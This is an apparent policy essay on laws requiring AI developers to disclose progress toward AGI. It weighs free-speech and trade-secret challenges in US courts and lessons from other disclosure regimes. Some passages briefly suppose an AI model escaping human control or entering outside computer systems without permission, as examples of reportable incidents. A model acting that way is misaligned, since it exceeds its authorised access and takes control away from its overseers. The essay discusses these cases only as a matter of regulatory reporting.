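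News alone could still speed up a race. A rival might stop exploring other approaches once it knew something was possible, or use the news to raise money. The effect would probably be small for a capability every frontier developer was already pursuing, such as automated AI research, and larger for an unexpected one. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that rival companies would race about as hard as they could anyway. That is less true of governments. A government that had paid little attention to AGI might start a national project after a public notice, but the same notice could persuade legislators to regulate.

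A reporting law can therefore require prompt notice of capabilities while leaving methods secret, but its drafters need to be careful about which facts are disclosed together. If a company publishes a test score along with the compute it used, and the compute needed for that score has suddenly fallen by 90%, rivals learn that a much better method exists and roughly how much compute it saves. Beyer's bill could make both figures public when a company releases a model. For models still in internal use, a law could make the score public and restrict the compute figure to auditors.

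## Free speech and trade secret challenges in US courts

A law that requires a company to publish a model's test score compels speech, even if the company can keep its methods secret. Companies can challenge such a law under the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. If the law exposes valuable information, they can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. No court has yet ruled on a duty to report progress toward AGI. The closest rulings concern social media, carbon emissions, drug prices and AI training data, and most come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

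### Three tests for compelled speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict scrutiny** | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| **Intermediate scrutiny** | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary |
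| **Zauderer** | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to its interest, and no undue burden |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and usually survive the Zauderer test, so the two sides often argue most about which test applies. Commercial speech includes advertisements and other offers to do business, but courts disagree about what else it includes.

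The Zauderer test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer. His advertisements told clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose this. Some judges and companies would limit the test to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements, though this is still a minority view.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test in another way. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the test because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial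 disclosures about products.

Lower courts have since had to decide what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a requirement to tell customers that carrying a cell phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. But courts have blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risks. A law requiring a company to warn that its model might escape human control would probably face the same objection.

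### Content moderation reports

In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether its terms of service defined categories of content such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and provide any definitions. It also had to report how many posts it had flagged in each category. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

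X Corp., which owns the platform X, argued that the law required it to state opinions on divisive subjects and that the resulting controversy would pressure it to change its policies. California replied that the law only required companies to be transparent about a product, and that a company with no policy on a subject didn't have to adopt one. The trial judge applied Zauderer and sided with the state.

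The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It accepted that terms of service might be commercial speech, but held that a company's views on what counts as hate speech are not, even when written into a policy. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the provisions could survive it. The court suggested that California could have asked for less, such as whether a company moderated a category of content at all, or a sample of the posts it had removed. It blocked only the provisions tied to the state's categories, and told the trial court to decide whether the rest of the reporting duty could stand without them.

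The trial judge had seemed to suggest that a disclosure is commercial speech if it is aimed at potential customers and might affect whether they use the platform. The Ninth Circuit rejected that test. It reasoned that customers might also care about the politics of a company's managers, but a law forcing the company to disclose those politics would not compel only commercial speech. Supporters of AI reporting laws therefore need a better justification than people's interest in the reports.

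### Emissions data and climate forecasts

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. The challengers included the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). A divided panel let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it held that the Constitution probably bars the state from requiring companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to publish an assessment of their own financial risks from climate change.

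WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they are facts about its operations that matter to investors. The requirement to report them passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. The court considered emissions elsewhere in the supply chain too remote from the company's own business.

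The risk assessments failed for a reason that matters more for AGI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. The court distinguished these judgments from records of past emissions. The ruling is preliminary, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still review it.

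### xAI's challenge to the training data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train generative AI systems available in the state. The summaries cover the data's general sources and approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or AI-generated material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

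xAI argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague to follow, and took its trade secrets without payment. In a passage quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies develop their models. It also claimed that the state's real aim was to root out certain biases in training data. California defended the law as a way to inform consumers.

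Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. xAI's bias argument failed because the language it cited came from a supporter's testimony, and the statute itself does not require disclosures about bias. He did not apply Zauderer, since the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead and found it too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, but he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

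xAI's evidence was a weakness at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company that showed exactly which fact a rival could use, and how, would have a stronger case.

xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, took California's side. It argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. That a free speech group supports the law shows that people who care about the First Amendment don't all see disclosure as a threat to it. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California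 force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse the ruling, and that the court had published no decision by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

If California wins because the court treats the summaries as commercial speech, a law requiring test scores for released models should be fairly safe from free speech challenges in the Ninth Circuit. If xAI wins on free speech grounds, states may struggle to make developers disclose even basic facts about AI products on sale.

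### Trade secrets as property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get permission to sell pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data submitted in those years. After 1978, companies had notice that the agency could disclose safety data. Monsanto had no takings claim for data it submitted after that, because it had accepted the terms in return for permission to sell its products. Even where disclosure was a taking, the usual remedy was compensation rather than an order blocking disclosure.

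A federal appeals court in Boston was less willing to treat permission to sell as a fair exchange. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies that had guarded their recipes for decades challenged a Massachusetts law that made them list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. The court ruled for the companies. According to the lead opinion, Massachusetts offered little in return for destroying valuable secrets, since the companies could already sell cigarettes legally.

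An AI company can make a similar argument, because it generally needs no license to sell a model. A state could reply that frontier models are dangerous, like pesticides. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gives that reply some support, because the Supreme Court distinguished Monsanto's pesticides from raisins partly on the ground that raisins are not dangerous. A state would still take a risk if it published a secret training method on that basis.

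In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), drug companies challenged an Oregon law on price increases. The law let companies mark information as a trade secret, which the state could then publish only if the public interest required it. The court rejected the claim that any such publication would be an unconstitutional taking. Even the judge who dissented on free speech agreed, because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest exception, so no company could reasonably expect absolute protection. A legislature can therefore reduce the risk of a successful takings claim by announcing its disclosure rules before companies develop the secrets.

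Redaction clauses, like those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, avoid most of the problem by letting companies remove trade secrets before anything becomes public. However, companies may remove too much. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, an average of more than four per report. The state had never published any of the information claimed as secret. An AI law could let an agency reject unjustified claims and list a few facts that companies may not redact, such as scores on particular tests. A score describes what a model can do without explaining how to build it, so a company would struggle to show that publication had destroyed a valuable secret. It would have a stronger case if the score revealed an unreleased model or an unexpected breakthrough.

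### An incident, a score and an opinion

Suppose a state required frontier developers to do three things:

1. Tell a state agency within 72 hours if a model enters an outside computer system without permission.
2. Publish each model's score on a named test, along with the test conditions, within two weeks.
3. Publish an opinion every year on how near the company is to AGI.

The first duty, to report incidents, is the safest from legal challenge because it requires a company only to tell officials a fact about something that has already happened. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit noted that governments already require many such reports, including reports of injuries linked to medical devices. It saw "several compelling reasons" to review them more leniently than statements that companies must make directly to the public, although it upheld Oregon's law as a regulation of commercial speech. If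 a court applied strict scrutiny to the incident reports, perhaps because an unreleased model is not yet a product, the state could argue that they protect public safety and require little information. A trade secret claim would be weak if the agency kept the technical details confidential.

The wording of an incident law would still matter. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online businesses to file confidential reports on how their services might harm children. The businesses had to give opinions about harmful content, and confidentiality was not enough to save the law. An incident law should therefore require companies to report what the model did before requiring them to judge how dangerous that was. SB 53's deception category mixes the two, since the company must decide whether the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

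Requiring developers to publish a score is somewhat riskier. Judge Bernal treated training data summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products, and a released model's score does the same. An unreleased model has no customers, so the state would have to argue that the score informs investors, as California did with emissions. That argument is reasonable because a company's value depends heavily on its next model, but no court has accepted it for AI. A state could reduce the risk by collecting the scores and publishing them itself. The Ninth Circuit noted that courts have repeatedly considered this approach narrowly tailored, because companies don't have to deliver the state's message to their customers.

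The name of the test could also lead to a free speech challenge. A law requiring a company to publish "the percentage of these 500 programming tasks that the model completed" would require the company to state a fact. If the legislature called the same number an "AGI score" or a "danger score", the company could object that the state was making it endorse a contested theory.

The third duty would probably fail. AGI has no agreed definition, the answer is a prediction, and politicians and researchers disagree sharply about it. The climate risk assessments had all three problems to some degree, and the Ninth Circuit rejected them. A state would also struggle to show that it needed the company's opinion, since it could require the underlying facts and publish its own forecast. Requiring a company to publish a forecast it had already written for its own use would not clearly help, because the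 court in *X Corp.* held that writing an opinion into a policy did not make it commercial speech. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers, and an American law requiring this would face similar objections even if the forecasts stayed confidential.

Legislators would lose less than they might expect by not requiring developers to forecast when they will reach AGI. Outsiders could make their own forecasts if developers reported test scores with dates and the share of their research done by AI systems, as defined by law. Company leaders already volunteer their forecasts in interviews.

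### Whether anyone has challenged the state AI laws

No company appears to have sued over SB 53 by early December 2026. In their June review, Sokhansanj and Arnold treated AB 2013 as the early test case and named no suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act and SB 315 are not yet in force, so companies may wait to see how officials apply them before suing. Companies may also see little to gain from a suit, since the largest developers published safety frameworks and system cards before any state required them.

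SB 53's incident reports look fairly secure for the reasons above. The provision most vulnerable to challenge is probably the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. Like the climate reports, these summaries concern uncertain future harm, and the state has defined the risks companies must discuss. California could respond that each developer is assessing its own product by its own methods, and that preventing mass casualties is a stronger interest than informing investors. This argument is strong for test results but weaker for a company's overall judgment of how likely a catastrophe is.

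A Ninth Circuit ruling on SB 53 would not bind federal courts reviewing the New York and Illinois laws, because those states are in different appeals circuits. Nearly identical provisions could be upheld in one state and struck down in another until the Supreme Court took a case.

Legislators can limit how much of a reporting law is lost if a court finds part of it unlawful. In both *X Corp.* and the climate case, the Ninth Circuit sent the dispute back to the trial court to decide whether the lawful provisions could survive without the unlawful ones. A law that puts incidents, scores and risk judgments in separate sections, and states that each should stand if another is struck down, would give a judge an easy way to keep the incident reporting requirement.

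## What disclosure rules have done in other industries

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not started, so nobody can yet measure their long-run effects. Some older disclosure rules have decades of results. *Full Disclosure* (2009), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, analyzes 18 such policies in the United States and elsewhere. It concludes that disclosure policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive", and that the information is often incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people who receive it.

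Their Transparency Policy Project describes a successful policy as a cycle:

1. People notice new facts that a company has had to disclose.
2. They act on those facts, for instance by buying from someone else.
3. The company notices their reaction and changes its behavior to stay competitive.

Disclosure rules are most likely to work when people can use the facts in a decision they already make. Someone buying a new car, for example, can compare fuel economy at the dealership. Hardly anyone regularly makes a decision that depends on how close a company is to AGI. Disclosure might also backfire by encouraging a company to speed up, if fast progress is what most impresses its customers and investors.

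### Toxic chemicals

Since 1987, US industrial plants have had to report their releases of certain chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures, but the inventory itself doesn't limit what a plant may release. A law requiring AI companies to report test scores or how much of their research is automated would also produce numbers without setting limits.

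Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell early on by 42% from the 1988 level, or nearly 1.5 billion pounds, according to the Mackinac Center, a think tank. EPA's *Trends in Releases* shows that total releases fell another 21% from 2013 to 2022, mainly because metal mines disposed of less waste on land. When EPA published its analysis of the 2023 data, it presented the decline as proof that industry can grow while protecting the environment, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

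Some of the decline may not have been real. Plants report their own figures, and the large drops they reported in air emissions did not always match readings from EPA's monitors. The figures for lead and nitric acid also didn't fit Benford's law, which says that in many large sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented or careless figures often break that pattern. A later test of the inventory found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation, so the problem may not extend far beyond a few chemicals. Individual errors can still be large. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it didn't exist.

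Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate a decline. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes, processes or uses more than a certain amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant that releases a tenth of what it uses cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900. Its actual releases fall by 2%, from 1,010 pounds to 990, but its reported releases fall to zero. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) used Massachusetts data to estimate how much such exemptions affect conclusions about plants' performance. SB 53's compute threshold could distort AI reports in the same way if a company's newest model fell just below it.

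Publicity was probably not the only cause of the real reductions. The economist Linda Bui found that disclosure may have contributed to the fall in petroleum refineries' reported releases but did not cause it alone. Refineries also had to comply with other pollution rules, which makes the effect of publicity hard to isolate.

Total pounds are a poor measure of danger. Suppose a plant releases 10,000 pounds of a mild chemical and 100 pounds of one that is 1,000 times as toxic. If it halves its releases of the mild chemical, its total falls by about 50%, but its toxicity-weighted total falls by less than 5%, from 110,000 to 105,000. *Information Disclosure Policy* (Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, 2008) found a similar gap in US states that simply passed on the data, where total pounds fell but health risks barely changed. Health risks fell significantly in states that processed the data to make it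 more useful.

AI companies' figures would need the same kind of processing. Like total pounds of pollution, the share of code that AI writes is easy to publish but a poor measure of what matters. A reporting law could pay CAISI or a university to turn companies' raw figures into comparable estimates of how fast research is going. Those figures would be harder to check than a factory's, because a factory's report can be compared with readings from an air monitor beyond its fence, while nothing outside a data center can measure how much research a model is doing.

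### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to post a letter grade from their health inspections in the window, starting in January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but now customers could see the result before they sat down.

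*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection records with restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. The results seemed to show that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants became cleaner. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, and the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and estimated that the grades reduced them by 20%.

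*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputes the finding on illness. It extends the hospital data from five years to 26 and adds laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak, mostly from contaminated eggs, in Southern California in the years before grading began. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

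| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| **1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles)** | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 alone, the rate fell by 19.5% in Los Angeles and by 40.8% in Orange County. From 1997 to 1999, the change in Los Angeles minus the change in Orange County was

(11.8 − 20.0) − (11.0 − 20.3) = −8.2 + 9.3 = +1.1.

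If the grades had prevented a fifth of the cases, this number should have been clearly negative. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading rules, and found the same apparent effect there.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that illness did fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. Ho and colleagues have the stronger case on illness, since the outbreak explains the pattern without assuming that Los Angeles's grades improved hygiene in San Diego. They did not retest the findings on revenue and inspection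 scores, so the grades may well have changed how customers and restaurants behaved.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades before anyone reexamined the reported fall in illness. Officials or commentators had cited that fall in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. States have copied AI laws even faster. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before California's SB 53 took effect. To know in ten years whether these laws worked, agencies should start collecting data now on incidents that the laws don't cover and on what companies disclosed before the laws applied. Otherwise, a law could lead companies to write more risk assessments without anyone being able to tell whether it reduced harm.

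Restaurants improved almost as much where displaying the card was voluntary. Once inspectors issue a standard card, a restaurant with an A has reason to show it, and customers may assume that one without a card on display got a low grade. Jin and Leslie cautioned that restaurants may also have improved because they expected display to become mandatory soon. AI companies' voluntary disclosures don't create the same pressure, because each company chooses its own tests and a missing score doesn't reliably indicate a poor result. CAISI could change that by issuing scores in a standard format, even if companies could decide whether to publish them.

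The effect of a disclosure also depends on how it is presented. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp, which began showing hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones, and a prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%. A warning deep inside a long system card is unlikely to have the effect of a prominent alert.

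### Executive pay

Disclosing executives' pay was supposed to embarrass companies into paying less. But rival companies and the executives can also read the figures, so studies of pay disclosure offer some evidence on whether disclosing progress toward AGI would make AI companies race.

The United States began requiring listed companies to disclose top executives' pay in 1934, after lawsuits revealed that the president of Bethlehem Steel had received $1.6 million in 1929. *Does Disclosure affect CEO Pay Setting?* (Mas, 2016) compares pay at more than 350 companies before and after the change. The earlier data come from a survey Congress ordered of pay from 1928 to 1932, when companies still kept it secret.

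Average pay for chief executives did not fall and, if anything, rose compared with the incomes of other high earners. Companies that had paid less than others of their size and industry tended to catch up, while most of those that had paid more made no cuts. Only the most conspicuous salaries fell sharply, by about 80% at the very top. Mas warns against attributing all this to disclosure, since it happened during the Great Depression. But he found no similar narrowing of pay among hourly workers, so a general effect of the Depression is a less likely explanation.

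A more recent rule had a similar result. In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring companies to explain how they set executive pay. Chicago Booth's *How More Pay Disclosure Has Pushed Up Executive Compensation* describes research by Brandon Gipper of Stanford, who compared companies that had to comply at different times because their fiscal years differed. Total pay rose by 14% at the first companies to comply. One possible reason is that the reports helped headhunters match executives with companies and helped executives argue for raises. Another is that boards switched to stricter formulas, which made bonuses riskier, so executives needed higher pay to accept them.

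*Does Better Access to Disclosure Curb CEO Pay?* (Babenko, Bennett and Wang, 2025) found the opposite effect when the SEC put company filings online between 1993 and 1996. Companies did not have to disclose anything new, but people no longer had to pay a data vendor or visit one of three reading rooms to see the filings. The SEC moved companies online in ten waves, so the researchers could compare those already online with those still waiting. Pay ended up 7% to 15% lower at the companies already online. The effect was stronger at companies with unions and in left-leaning states, which suggests that pressure came more from employees and the public than from large shareholders. More chief executives also left voluntarily.

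The difference may be due to who gained the most from each change. The 2006 rule gave executives and boards better details to bargain with, while online filings mainly helped people who had struggled to get any information. For AI, a plain public notice of a new capability is probably more like the online filings, and a detailed breakdown of a company's compute is more like the 2006 rule.

The comparison with pay has limits. A board can raise a salary quickly, but a company can't make its models more capable just by learning that a rival is ahead. It can, however, quickly cut testing time or let AI agents work with less human approval. If a company that tests each model for 12 weeks before using it internally learns from mandatory reports that its competitors take four, it may decide to cut eight weeks. A law that makes such figures public should also set a minimum, so that companies don't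 match the least careful one.

### Tobacco and oil companies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report that shaped SB 53, describes the tobacco industry as an example of what can happen when companies don't have to disclose what they know. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasized uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on each pack, and federal regulation preempted stronger efforts by states. Lawsuits exposed the companies' evidence and led to a 1998 settlement that required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

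Oil companies also knew about the danger of global warming well before they acknowledged it. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose their internal findings and that independent experts should verify them.

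Tobacco and oil companies had a motive and an opportunity to hide evidence, but their histories can't show how much a disclosure law would have helped. Independent scientists had reached similar conclusions about smoking and the climate, and governments were still slow to act. Disclosure would have made denial much harder for the companies, but smokers would still have been addicted and the world would still have depended on oil.

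A researcher in 2026 needs a company's permission to study an AI model that exists only on its servers, while a doctor in 1954 could study smokers without asking a tobacco company. That makes a disclosure law more valuable for AI than for cigarettes. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Many AI companies have supported transparency and published safety frameworks, and the leaders of several openly warn that their technology could be catastrophic. The public mostly lacks details, such as how capable the unreleased models are and how well the companies can control them.

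The tobacco case also shows why the content of a disclosure matters. Tobacco companies satisfied the law by printing a single line on cigarette packs, without revealing what they knew. If a law didn't require test results, an AI company could likewise comply with a notice that "an advanced capability may present risks."

### When people can't walk away

A diner can avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade, but someone worried about AGI who cancelled a chatbot subscription would still live in a society that AGI was changing. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that people can't meaningfully "opt out" of AI in general once it is widespread.

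Disclosure appears to have improved drinking water even though most households can't choose another supplier. Since the late 1990s, US utilities have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of drinking water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the reports to customers, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. Customers could complain to officials, who already had standards to enforce. No comparable standard limits how far an AI company may automate its research, so a voter who reads that a company has automated 60% of its research can't point to a violation.

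For AGI, then, most of the response to disclosure has to come through law, research and markets. Insurers could charge more after an AI escapes, and a bank could refuse to give an AI agent access to its systems until the developer fixed a fault. These market reactions would give companies a reason to be careful. News of rapid progress could have the opposite effect, because investors may invest heavily in whichever company seems closest to AGI.

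Lawmakers could make a public response more likely by requiring someone to make a decision in response to each report. For example, if a high automation figure led to an inspection, the law could give CAISI 30 days to publish either a recommendation or its reasons for not making one. Insurers, researchers and legislators would then have an independent assessment to act on, and voters would know which officials had seen the report and what they decided.
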